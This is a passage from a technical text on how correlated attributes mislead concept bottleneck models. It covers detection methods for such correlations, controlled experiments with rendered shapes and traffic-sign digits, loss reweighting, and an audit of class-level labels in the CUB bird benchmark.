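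Some types of predictor can miss a correlation that others find. A linear regression on the four invented signs predicts 0.5 for every arrow, while a decision tree that splits the signs by shape and then by border gets them all right. Accuracy also has to be compared with the base rate, because a predictor that always answers "no necktie" is right 92.7% of the time.

When attributes are labeled per class, the table of labels is enough to detect correlations without training a model. The other attributes determine a given attribute unless two classes differ only in that attribute. In GTSRB, the speed limit signs for 100 and 120 differ only in the digit 2, and those for 20 and 120 differ only in the digit 1, so the other attributes determine neither digit. They do determine the octagon, because no other sign matches the stop sign in everything but shape.

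Another option is to check the rank of the class-attribute table, which has one row per class, one column per attribute (1 if the class has the attribute, 0 if not), and an added column of ones. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is lower than the number of columns, at least one attribute is an exact weighted sum of the other columns.

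In GTSRB, the columns must be linearly dependent, because the 43 attributes and the column of ones make 44 columns and there are only 43 rows. Four exact relations are easy to spot: "octagonal" equals "stop", "yellow" equals "square", the four main colours add up to 1 on every sign, and so do the four shapes. The rank is therefore at most 40.

However, the rank check detects only linear relations between attributes. The table of invented signs has four columns, counting the column of ones, and its rank is 4, so the check misses the rule for the arrow. The check also helps little with image-level labels, because a few labelling errors are enough to break an exact relation.

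Clustering gives a quick overview of correlated groups, but it is based on pairwise correlations, so it misses any relationships they miss. Park and He turned each correlation $r$ in CelebA into a distance, $(1 - r)/2$, and grouped the closest attributes into seven clusters. One cluster contains makeup, smiling and youth, and another contains facial hair, signs of ageing, neckties and "male".

With this distance, attributes that have a strong negative correlation are far apart. Lipstick and "male" have a correlation of -0.79, so they end up in different clusters, although the lipstick label nearly determines the "male" label. A distance based on the absolute value of the correlation would keep them together.

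### Attributes that nobody labelled

Labels alone can't reveal a correlation with an unlabeled attribute. For example, *Decompose-and-Compose* mentions that short hair seems to correlate with non-blond hair in CelebA. The dataset has no attribute for hair length, so this had to be judged by looking at the images.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) developed a more systematic search in which people make the final judgement. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes of animals and objects, but not with attributes. They call a visual feature *core* if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

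Their candidates came from a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because single units in such networks often respond to patterns people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units in the next-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. Crowdworkers saw the five images that activated a unit most, with heatmaps of the relevant area and versions altered to exaggerate the pattern. Five workers then decided whether the pattern was part of the object, a separate object or the background.

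They judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), covered all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. A feature could be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" but spurious for "marmot".

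Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) later turned the workers' written notes into a list of 2,020 candidate concepts in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. But Singla and Feizi's method needs five people for every feature, and it can find only patterns that the chosen network already relies on. The two researchers warn that it may also miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

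### How ConceptScope sorts concepts automatically

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, replaced the workers with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that turns a vector into a much longer one with nearly all entries at zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to correspond to one recurring visual pattern. For an input $z$ and its long version $f(z)$, training minimises

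$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \mathrm{SAE}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(z) \rVert_1$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises active entries. The inputs come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Choi and Lim expanded its vectors from 1,024 entries to 32,768 and trained on ImageNet. They then dropped the entries that never became strongly active, or were active in too many images, which left 3,103. A language model named these for human readers, but the sorting doesn't use the names.

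The sorting begins by asking whether a concept defines a class or only accompanies it. The autoencoder shows roughly where in the image a concept is active, so the program can blank out that area or keep nothing else. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be CLIP's similarity score between image $x$ and the class name $y$. *Necessity* and *sufficiency* are averages, over images of the class, of

$$N = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without the concept})}, \qquad S = \frac{P(y \mid \text{only the concept})}{P(y \mid x)}$$

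The alignment score is the mean of $N$ and $S$. In one "freight car" example, the whole image scores 0.25, the image without the train scores 0.20, and the train alone scores 0.27. This gives $N = 1.25$, $S = 1.08$ and an alignment score of about 1.17. Blanking out the railway tracks hardly changes the image's score, and keeping only the tracks lowers it. The train is therefore a *target* concept and the tracks are a *context* concept.

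A context concept counts as a *bias* concept for a class if its average activation in that class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. Across ImageNet and two collections of food and scene photographs, classes have an average of 2.45 bias concepts. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

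CLIP has learned correlations of its own, which could distort the sorting. Choi and Lim tested this by pasting albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP gave the ocean versions a higher score, but the alignment scores still put the ocean among the context concepts in both cases. The alignment scores come from comparing each image with an altered copy of itself, so a general preference for one background largely cancels out.

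To measure accuracy, Choi and Lim matched single entries of the autoencoder to human labels in six datasets. The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, was 0.72. It was 0.81 for 15 CelebA attributes, but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. A method based on automatic captions averaged 0.58. The autoencoder's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used labelled images to pick the best entry for each attribute, whereas a user with unlabelled attributes would have to find it without them.

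ConceptScope also tests whether its method finds biases that were deliberately built in or already documented. For each bias, the score is the percentage of the ten most strongly activating test images that show the attribute. ConceptScope and two older methods all scored 100% on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, so these tests no longer separate the better methods. On a harder benchmark with six classes and six backgrounds, ConceptScope scored 73 to 74% and the best older method 60 to 67%. The score covers only ten images per attribute, so it gives little indication of how many cases the method misses.

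The rule for bias concepts has the same weakness as the 99.35% figure. It compares a concept's strength with that of other concepts in the same class, but not with its own strength in other classes, so it can flag a concept that is common in every class. Dropping the most widespread entries reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The rule also detects only concepts that are unusually common, so it would miss the absence of neckties in pictures of blond people.

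The method can also miss correlations because of limits in CLIP and the autoencoder. A pattern that CLIP barely represents can't become a clear concept, and the location maps have only 16 by 16 cells, which is too coarse for many small details. Attributes that always occur together are even harder to separate. The penalty on active entries favors using one entry for both, so "octagonal" and "stop" might well come out as a single concept. Even if they had separate entries, blanking out the octagon would also remove the letters.

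## When a concept predictor learns a correlated attribute instead

The concept predictor, the part of a concept bottleneck model that produces the concept scores, learns from yes/no labels that don't mark where in the image an attribute is. It can therefore learn any visual pattern that predicts those labels. If two attributes nearly always occur together, it can label one almost correctly by detecting the other.

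### Why training rewards the easier attribute

Take a network that has learned to recognise rings and now has to learn balls, which appear in almost the same training images. Reusing the ring score for balls gives a wrong answer only on the independent samples, the images with exactly one of the two. If these make up a share $d$ of the images, copying is right on the remaining $1-d$. For two attributes that each occur in half of the images, $\phi = 1 - 2d$, so the accuracy of copying is

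$$1 - d = \frac{1+\phi}{2}$$

If a concept and a correlated attribute each appear in half the images, a predictor that outputs the attribute's label instead of the concept's has a concept accuracy of 75% at a phi of 0.5, 95% at 0.9 and 100% at 1. Its accuracy is the same on a test set with the same correlation, so a predictor can score 95% without having learned the concept at all.

How easily a network can extract each of the two attributes partly determines which one it learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease *availability* and distinguish it from *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They drew a circle and a square in each image, and the colour of each shape indicated the class with 90% reliability. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to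 the square. With an availability ratio of four to one, the network favoured the circle even when the square was more predictive. In simpler tests, linear models showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The few images that could correct the mistake also have little influence on training. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained on clusters of images, most of which share a shortcut. The network's error along a given pattern shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta \lambda t}$, where $t$ is the training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is larger for patterns from larger clusters. The network therefore learns the majority's pattern first. In a simple case where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the pattern of cluster $k$ ends up with a weight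 of size

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{s^2 + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and $s^2$ is the average variance within clusters. If $m_k = 1$ for both clusters and $s^2 = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the images has a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.05, so the larger cluster's pattern counts six times as much even after training has finished. If the images in each cluster are nearly identical, with $s^2 = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and most of the imbalance disappears.

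For a concept predictor, the dependent samples are the large clusters and the independent samples are the small ones. The formula holds for a linear network with squared error, so it can't predict the accuracy of a real concept model. But Lim and colleagues observed the same preference in a small nonlinear network and in ResNet-18.

### Three tests beyond accuracy

Heidemann and colleagues propose three tests to find out whether a predictor has learned a concept or something that accompanies it.

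*Concept removal accuracy* measures what happens when the concept disappears from the image:

$$\text{removal accuracy} = \frac{\text{true positives that switch to "absent" after removal}}{\text{all true positives}}$$

A predictor that relies on another attribute gives the same answer after the concept is removed from an image, so its removal accuracy is low. Measuring removal accuracy requires an edited copy of each image. This is easy for computer-generated scenes, where the program can leave out an object, but photographs usually need editing by hand. Colours and shapes are especially hard to remove, since a traffic sign, for example, must have some colour and some outline.

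In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) alter or mask irrelevant parts of an image and check that the concept score stays the same. However, the edit itself can also affect the score. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) avoid perturbation-based tests of where a model looks in *CBM-Bench* because these can introduce artefacts.

A faulty predictor can pass the removal test. Suppose the score for "ball" is high only when an image shows both a ball and a ring. Removing the ball lowers the score, as it should, but the predictor still misses every ball that appears without a ring.

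The *pointing game* uses a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an image affects a score. An image counts as a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside a mask that outlines the concept, and accuracy is the share of images that are hits. The test needs a mask for every concept in every image. It also fails when concepts overlap. For example, a mask for "octagonal" would cover the whole stop sign, so a predictor that responds only to the letters would still score a hit.

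Saliency maps are unreliable in themselves, and Heidemann and colleagues advise combining the pointing game with other tests. Alshami and colleagues show how much the choice of map matters. They use a variant that counts the share of all positive saliency inside the mask,

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{h,w}\, A^{+}_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} A^{+}_{h,w}}$$

where $A^{+}_{h,w}$ is the positive saliency at a pixel and $M_{h,w}$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The same type of bottleneck model on CUB scored 0.28 with one common method (Grad-CAM), 0.65 with a refinement of it (Guided Grad-CAM) and 0.22 with a third. The ranking of the six models they compared changed too. Low values are also hard to interpret for small parts, because a map spread evenly over the image would score only the share of the area that the mask covers.

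The *difference in test accuracy* compares a predictor's accuracy on the dependent and the independent samples of a pair. Heidemann and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it, so that rare concepts don't distort the result. A predictor that has learned the concept itself should do about equally well on both sets. One that copies the other attribute perfectly gets 100% on the dependent samples and 0% on the independent ones. The gap reverses for attributes that rarely occur together, because a predictor that marks the concept present exactly when the other attribute is absent is right on the independent samples and wrong on the dependent ones.

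This comparison needs only labels, so it is the easiest of the tests to run on an existing benchmark. However, strong correlations leave few or no independent samples. In a benchmark with class-level labels, a gap can also arise because the independent samples all come from a few classes that are harder to recognise.

### Results on birds and traffic signs

Heidemann and colleagues trained only the concept predictors, not the class predictor. They used a large pretrained network for the birds, as in the original bottleneck model, and a ResNet-18 for the signs. They trained five models per dataset from different random starting points.

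In one photograph, edited by hand, the researchers erased the bill of a bird that had three bill attributes: a black bill, an all-purpose bill shape, and a bill shorter than the head. *Concept-based Models*, a summary by the researchers' institute, Fraunhofer IKS, explains that the scores for these attributes should drop below 0.5 once the bill is gone. All three stayed high, and two stayed high even after the researchers removed the whole head, so those two scores must have come from the rest of the bird or from the background. This single example can't show how common the error is.

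The comparison of dependent and independent samples covers far more of the benchmark. On CUB, accuracy on independent samples fell as the correlation between two attributes rose. For negatively correlated attributes, accuracy was lower on the dependent samples, as expected if the models infer one attribute from the absence of the other. The evidence on negative correlations is weaker, because only one pair has a phi below -0.6, although another 268 lie between -0.6 and -0.2.

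GTSRB showed a similar trend, but with only 18 testable pairs and wide confidence intervals. Heidemann and colleagues therefore examined the digits 1 and 2, the most correlated of these pairs. Accuracy for "2" was lower on the independent samples, while accuracy for "1" was about the same on both sets. This suggests that the models infer the 2 partly from the 1 but recognise the 1 without relying on the 2.

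The removal test gave a different result. The team erased each digit in turn from images that showed both, which in GTSRB are all 120 km/h signs. Erasing the 1 hardly changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. According to this test, the score for "1" depends on the 2 and not on the 1.

The models varied widely on the image without the 2, and in some of them neither digit seemed to matter. The researchers suspect that the models use other features, which a comparison of two labelled attributes can't reveal. One such feature could be the length of the number. The signs with a 1 are also the only ones with a three-digit limit, so a predictor could recognise "1" from the narrower digits or their spacing. Erasing the 1 from a 120 sign leaves a narrow, off-centre "20", which would still have these features.

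Each test has a weakness that could explain part of the disagreement. Erasing the 2 leaves a 1 and a 0 with a gap between them, unlike any German speed limit sign, so the strangeness of the image may have affected the scores. The accuracy gap for "2" depends heavily on the two or three physical 20 km/h signs in the test set, the only ones with a 2 and no 1. The results are good evidence that the models haven't learned the digits cleanly, but they aren't good evidence of what the models have learned instead.

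### Controlled experiments with six shapes

Computer-generated images remove many of these difficulties because the researcher decides which combinations occur. Heidemann and colleagues used a program that renders simple 3D scenes. They defined six shapes as concepts: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangular faces). A full dataset had 10,000 images with two to four shapes each. They varied everything else at random, giving each object one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. They trained three ResNet-18 models per dataset and tested them on separate images in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

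The first experiment raised the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and kept the other shapes uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy for the icosphere fell after the correlation reached about 0.9.

If the icosphere and the torus each appear in about half of the images, a phi of 0.9 means that 5% of the images contain only one of the two shapes. In a dataset of 10,000, that is 500 images, of which about 250 show an icosphere without a torus. This seems to be close to the minimum the network needed. When the researchers trained on only 50, 40, 30 or 20% of the data, accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at lower correlations than with the full dataset. With 20% of the data, a phi of 0.9 leaves only about 50 images of an icosphere without a torus.

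The icosphere was also harder to learn from little data than the ring when the two were uncorrelated. This fits the findings on availability, since a ring has a distinctive hole, while an icosphere looks much like a sphere.

The threshold of 0.9 is specific to this network and these shapes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which compares methods for finding known concepts inside networks, reports that simple classifiers trained on a network's activations identified concepts about equally well up to a pairwise correlation of 0.5 in the training data and got worse beyond that. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that every correlation below 0.9 is harmless.

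Heidemann and colleagues then used the shapes to check their own tests. They picked a model trained on half of the data at a correlation of 0.89, which they already knew was poor at recognising icospheres. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set, with the same correlation as the training data, did not reveal the problem, since copying the torus score would be right on about 94.5% of such images. Concept removal, the pointing game and the accuracy gap all identified the icosphere as the problem concept. The researchers chose this case because the problem was big enough to detect, so the result shows that the tests can work but not how small an error they would find.

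### Pairs of shapes that always occur together

For the next experiment, the team built a dataset for each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes, in which the two shapes had a correlation of 1. The table gives the accuracy for both shapes on uncorrelated test images, and the last column lists any other shape whose accuracy fell below 90%.

| Correlated pair | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape | Other shapes below 90% |
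|---|---|---|---|
| cube, sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | |
| cube, cylinder | 70.5% | 74.4% | |
| cube, cone | 45.1% | 99.8% | cylinder 80.7% |
| cube, torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | cylinder 77.2% |
| cube, icosphere | 66.2% | 76.9% | |
| sphere, cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% | |
| sphere, cone | 52.0% | 91.1% | |
| sphere, torus | 43.3% | 99.3% | icosphere 84.8% |
| sphere, icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | |
| cylinder, cone | 44.5% | 98.5% | cube 74.2% |
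| cylinder, torus | 46.9% | 99.3% | cube 74.6% |
| cylinder, icosphere | 70.3% | 73.6% | |
| cone, torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | |
| cone, icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | |
| torus, icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | sphere 82.3% |

In some pairs, such as torus and icosphere, the network learned one shape almost perfectly and the other not at all. In others, such as sphere and icosphere, accuracy on both shapes fell to around 70%. Accuracy was most robust for cone and torus, dropping sharply only when they were paired with each other. The researchers attribute this robustness to the two shapes' unusual features.

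The two accuracies in every row add up to roughly the same number, between 142.6% and 146.2%. The identical labels explain this. When two concepts have the same label in every training image, training gives the network no reason to score them differently. Suppose that it gives the same answer for both. On a test image with both shapes or neither, the answer can be right for both concepts. On an image with exactly one, it is right for one concept and wrong for the other. If the share of test images with both or neither is $a$, the two accuracies add up to

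$$2a + (1-a) = 1 + a$$

Six shapes allow 50 different combinations of two, three or four. For any given pair, 22 of the 50 contain both shapes or neither. If all combinations are equally common, $a$ is 0.44 and the sum is 144%, which is close to every row of the table.

The rule also explains the individual figures. A network that has learned only the torus and uses it for both concepts should score 100% for the torus and 44% for the icosphere. The measured values are 99.5% and 43.1%. A network that outputs "present" for both concepts whenever either shape is in the image should score 72% for each, and the measured values for the sphere and icosphere are 72.5% and 72.0%. So at a correlation of 1, a better score for one concept means a worse score for the other.

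Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, found a similar effect with playing cards. Each image showed three cards, and each card was a concept. In one version of the data, the three cards were drawn at random from the full deck. In another, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards, so the two and the four of hearts appeared only together.

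Concept accuracy was above 99.9% with both random cards and fixed hands, and slightly higher with fixed hands. But the saliency maps for most concepts placed 70 to 80% of the positive relevance on the correct card when the cards were random, and only a small share there when the hands were fixed. The exceptions with fixed hands were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands. Chest X-rays gave a similar result. When every image had the same set of positive findings, the maps for all the findings highlighted much the same area. When the findings varied from patient to patient, the maps differed, although they didn't always match the regions radiologists had outlined.

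The last column of the shapes table shows that accuracy can also fall for shapes that are uncorrelated with anything else in the dataset. Accuracy on cylinders, for example, fell to 77.2% in the dataset that paired cubes with tori. All six such drops occurred in rows where the network had failed to learn one of the paired shapes, with an accuracy below 47% on that shape. The shape that lost accuracy always resembled the one the network had failed to learn. Cylinder and cube affected each other, and so did sphere and icosphere.

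Heidemann and colleagues suggest that a network normally uses shared visual features to recognise similar shapes. If a correlation lets the network predict "cube" from the torus, it never develops the features for cubes, so it lacks them when it has to recognise cylinders. A check of pairwise correlations would not flag the cylinder, because its labels are uncorrelated with all the others.

### Training a separate model for each concept

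If shared features cause the loss of accuracy on uncorrelated shapes, using separate networks should prevent it. Heidemann and colleagues repeated the 15 experiments with one ResNet-18 per concept, and accuracy on the uncorrelated shapes mostly recovered. When cube and torus were correlated, accuracy for the cylinder rose by 21.1 points to 98.3%. When torus and icosphere were correlated, accuracy for the sphere rose by 17.2 points to 99.5%. Accuracy for the cube recovered less fully, to between 90 and 94%.

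The correlated shapes showed no overall gain. The torus gained 0.3 points and the icosphere lost 0.4. In the cylinder and icosphere pair, the cylinder gained 14.3 points and the icosphere lost 15.7. These results are expected when the labels are identical, because two separate networks that train on the same images and labels have the same task, even if their concepts have different names.

Separate models need more computation, since 43 sign attributes require 43 networks, and the researchers concede that this is a problem for real-time uses such as driving. Their institute has nevertheless developed the idea further. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) build a traffic sign classifier from independent concept modules. A developer can retrain one module with extra data for its concept without changing the others.

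Training a separate model for each concept can also go badly wrong, as a later test on birds shows. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses 38,400 realistic generated images of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, to test whether models trained on CUB detect the new attribute. A standard bottleneck model detected it in 40.8% of cases, and the version with one model per concept in only 0.39%.

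The separate models also never reported the attribute that the image generator had replaced, apparently because they output "absent" almost every time. Their accuracy on ordinary CUB images was 79.4%, against 96.7% for the standard model, and a predictor can get a fairly high figure this way because most attributes are absent from most birds. The result suggests that training failed to produce useful detectors in this case, rather than that separate networks are worse in principle. Still, the recovery seen with six simple shapes may not carry over to birds. The other models also did poorly. The best of them, a variant that represents each concept by a vector, detected 45.7% of the new attributes, compared with 94% for people.

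### Giving independent samples more weight

To help with the correlated concepts themselves, Heidemann and colleagues changed the loss. For a pair of concepts, they multiplied the loss on independent samples by a weight $w$ greater than 1:

$$L = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{dependent}} L_i + w \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{independent}} L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the concept loss on image $i$. An icosphere without a torus then counts as much as $w$ ordinary images, so copying the torus score becomes more costly. The team again trained one model per concept, and tested datasets with a single correlated pair.

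| Concept | Correlated with | Phi | Weight | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icosphere | torus | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| cube | cone | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| icosphere | torus | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| cube | cone | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

Weighting reduced the errors by between 30 and 55%, but none of these models matched those trained on uncorrelated data. A short calculation helps explain both the gain and its limit. If each shape is in half of the images, a phi of 0.94 means that 3% are independent samples. With a weight of 14, these account for

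$$\frac{14 \times 0.03}{14 \times 0.03 + 0.97} \approx 30\%$$

of the total weight. For the purposes of training, the correlation drops from 0.94 to about 0.4. A weight of 32 would bring it to zero. But the number of different images stays the same. In a dataset of 10,000, about 150 images show an icosphere without a torus, and the network sees the same 150 however much they count. It may end up memorising them instead of learning the shape.

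The weight is also hard to choose. The researchers compared weights on uncorrelated test images, which users of a real benchmark usually lack. Real benchmarks also have many correlated attribute pairs. A photograph of a bird with a yellow belly and a breast of another colour is an independent sample for that pair but a dependent sample for many others, so it has no single correct weight. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest more complex weighting schemes as future work.

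Weighting could only partly correct for the correlated digits on German speed limit signs in an existing benchmark. The training images of the 20 km/h sign could be given more weight, but they would still show only seven physical signs. For the digits 0 and 1, one of the two kinds of independent sample is missing. Extra weight on the 50 km/h sign would penalise a "0" predictor that responds only to the 1, but not one that responds to either digit, because no image in the dataset shows a 1 without a 0.

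For the octagon and the word "stop", both kinds of independent samples are missing, so the second sum in the loss is empty and changing $w$ doesn't change the loss. More generally, for two attributes that each occur in half of the images, the weight needed to cancel a correlation is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$, which grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches 1.

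## Class-level labels and concept scores on the bird benchmark

On the bird benchmark, CUB, a concept predictor can take a shortcut by recognising the species, without relying on any one correlated attribute. With the class-level labels that most researchers use, a predictor that identifies the species correctly can get every concept right, including those hidden in the photograph. This affects much of the field. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB.

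### From 312 image-level attributes to 112 class-level ones

Koh and colleagues cut the list from 312 attributes to 112 by taking a majority vote within each species and keeping only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. If workers marked a red crown in 33 of a species' 60 photographs and a spotted breast in 27, all 60 photographs get the label "red crown" and none gets "spotted breast".

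The vote removes some of the workers' errors, but it also removes real differences between birds of one species. Male cardinals are bright red and females are mostly brown, so if most of the photographs show males, the females get the males' labels too.

The result is a table with one row per species and 112 columns. A program that identifies the species and copies its row scores 100% on every concept. Even an imperfect one does well. If it names the right species 73% of the time, and its wrong guesses share 80% of their attributes with the right species, its concept accuracy is

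$$1 - 0.27 \times 0.20 \approx 95\%$$

The 80% is an assumption, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured the same 73% species accuracy and 95% concept accuracy for a standard CBM. A concept accuracy of 95% therefore can't rule out that the CBM works by copying rows, though the match doesn't show that it does.

The vote also affects the correlations between attributes, because it removes all variation in attribute labels within a species. If a branch hides the belly of a yellow-bellied bird, the photograph still has the label "yellow belly", so a network can't learn from that photograph that the label depends on the belly.

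### How well the labels match the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the vote changed by comparing the class-level labels with the original image-level ones for the same 112 attributes. The two agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Workers had recorded how certain they were of each label, and keeping only the most certain labels (about 55% of the pairs) raised the agreement to just 84%.

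The audit gives three reasons for the mismatch: some parts are not visible in some photographs, the vote overrides minority labels within a class, and workers made mistakes. In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent". These cases make up roughly 12% of all pairs, compared with 6% where the class-level label is "present" but the worker didn't mark the attribute.

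Most attributes are absent from most birds, so 82% is weaker agreement than it sounds. If a fifth of the class-level labels are "present", these figures imply that a quarter of the image-level labels are, and that 13.5% of pairs are "present" in both. The phi coefficient between the two sets of labels is then

$$\phi = \frac{0.135 - 0.20 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.5$$

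Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a predictor that followed the visible evidence would match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so a much higher accuracy must come from species cues. This conclusion is too strict because it treats one worker's judgement as the truth. If a worker called a reddish-brown belly red and the class-level vote corrected it, a faithful predictor would agree with the vote.

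Another result in the audit supports this doubt. A CBM trained on the image-level labels matched the class-level labels 84% of the time, but the image-level labels only 80%. Either training averaged out some of the workers' errors, or the model learned species cues even from labels that vary within a species. The 82% is therefore not a strict upper limit, but it's still hard to see how visible evidence alone could produce 95%.

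### How much the true attributes reveal about the species

If a bottleneck model really predicts a bird's species from its attributes, it shouldn't be much more accurate than a classifier given the true attributes. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from a photograph's image-level labels alone. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Class-level labels would have made the test pointless, since each species could be looked up in the table of labels.

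By comparison, the standard CBM reached 72.6%, and a *concept embedding model* (CEM) reached 76.9%. A CEM represents each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept score. The class predictor uses the mixed vectors, but the user sees only the scores.

The audit treats 37.5% as the middle of a range rather than an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and a yes/no label can't record how red a crown is, although an image network can use the shade. The comparison also mixes two kinds of label, since the 72.6% and 76.9% come from models trained on class-level labels. But the gap remains when the models are trained on image-level labels, where the CBM reaches 58.2% and the CEM 67.5%.

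Graded scores don't explain the whole gap either. When the researchers rounded the image-level CBM's scores to yes or no, a linear classifier could still identify the species from them 52.1% of the time. So the predicted answers reveal more about the species than the workers' yes/no labels do, possibly in part because the predictions contain fewer random errors.

### Where the extra information comes from

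Species information can reach the class prediction through the concept scores or by bypassing them. To tell these apart, Saralajew and colleagues used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a finished model's outputs. If a probe given only the concept scores does worse than the model, the model probably uses other information as well.

For the CEM trained on class-level labels, the probe reached 69.7%, about seven points below the model's own accuracy. With image-level labels, the gap was 15 points. A probe on the CEM's vectors recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy, so the information is in the vectors, which the user doesn't see. The CBM's gaps were smaller (3.6 and 1.0 points, respectively) and may only reflect that its class predictor was trained together with the image network and the probe was not.

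Rounding the scores to yes or no, a common way to prevent leakage, hardly helped with class-level labels. The probe still reached 69.5% for the CEM and 68.5% for the CBM. This makes sense because the pattern of yes/no answers is almost unique to each species.

To study how species information gets into the scores, the researchers varied how much of the image each feature could cover. They used BagNet, a type of network that computes every feature from a small square patch. At each position $(u,v)$ in the image, the model has a separate vector $\hat{z}_i$ for each concept $i$ and compares it with a learned concept vector $\hat{p}_i$. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

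$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\; \hat{z}_i(u,v) \cdot \hat{p}_i$$

Both vectors have length 1, so the score lies between -1 and 1. The models trained only on the class-level concept labels, and a probe then predicted the species from the resulting scores. The images were 224 pixels wide and cropped around the bird.

| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
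| most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The change from the whole image to 33-pixel patches is the most informative. Concept accuracy falls by only about five points but species accuracy falls by 29, so much of the species information in the scores came from outside any small patch. Results for smaller patches are harder to interpret because these patches also cut off legitimate evidence. A nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a bill, and a predictor that always answered "absent" could get about as many concepts right.

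The audit also notes that ResNet50 and BagNet differ in more than patch size, and that the experiments don't cover every combination of settings. Its results support an explanation of how species information gets in, but don't show exactly how much each cause contributes.

When the researchers also trained the 33-pixel model on species by adding the class loss, species accuracy from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

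Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to the 37.5% from the true attributes, but the same model trained on image-level labels reached only 25%, so the match is only approximate. Scores can also contain as much information as the true attributes but different information.

### The head standing in for the rest of the bird

In the patch-based model, each concept score comes from one identifiable patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch was in the right place. CUB includes the positions of 15 body parts. The table shows how often a concept's highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the part the concept describes.

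| Part described by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| wing | 21% | 39% |
| body | 18% | 46% |
| leg | 3% | 4% |
| tail | 1% | 8% |

With class-level labels, the patch that best predicts "yellow belly" is the one that best identifies the yellow-bellied species, which is often the head. With image-level labels, a photograph with a hidden belly is more likely to be labeled "absent", so the head predicts the label less reliably.

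The low figures for the wing and body show that the patches were in the wrong place, but not that they were on the head. The evidence that they were on the head comes from example patches, which were often there even for attributes of other parts, and from the blurring test below. The position test covers only visible parts and concepts that the model correctly predicted, and it leaves out size, overall shape and primary colour. Its grid is too coarse for legs and tails, which may partly explain their low figures.

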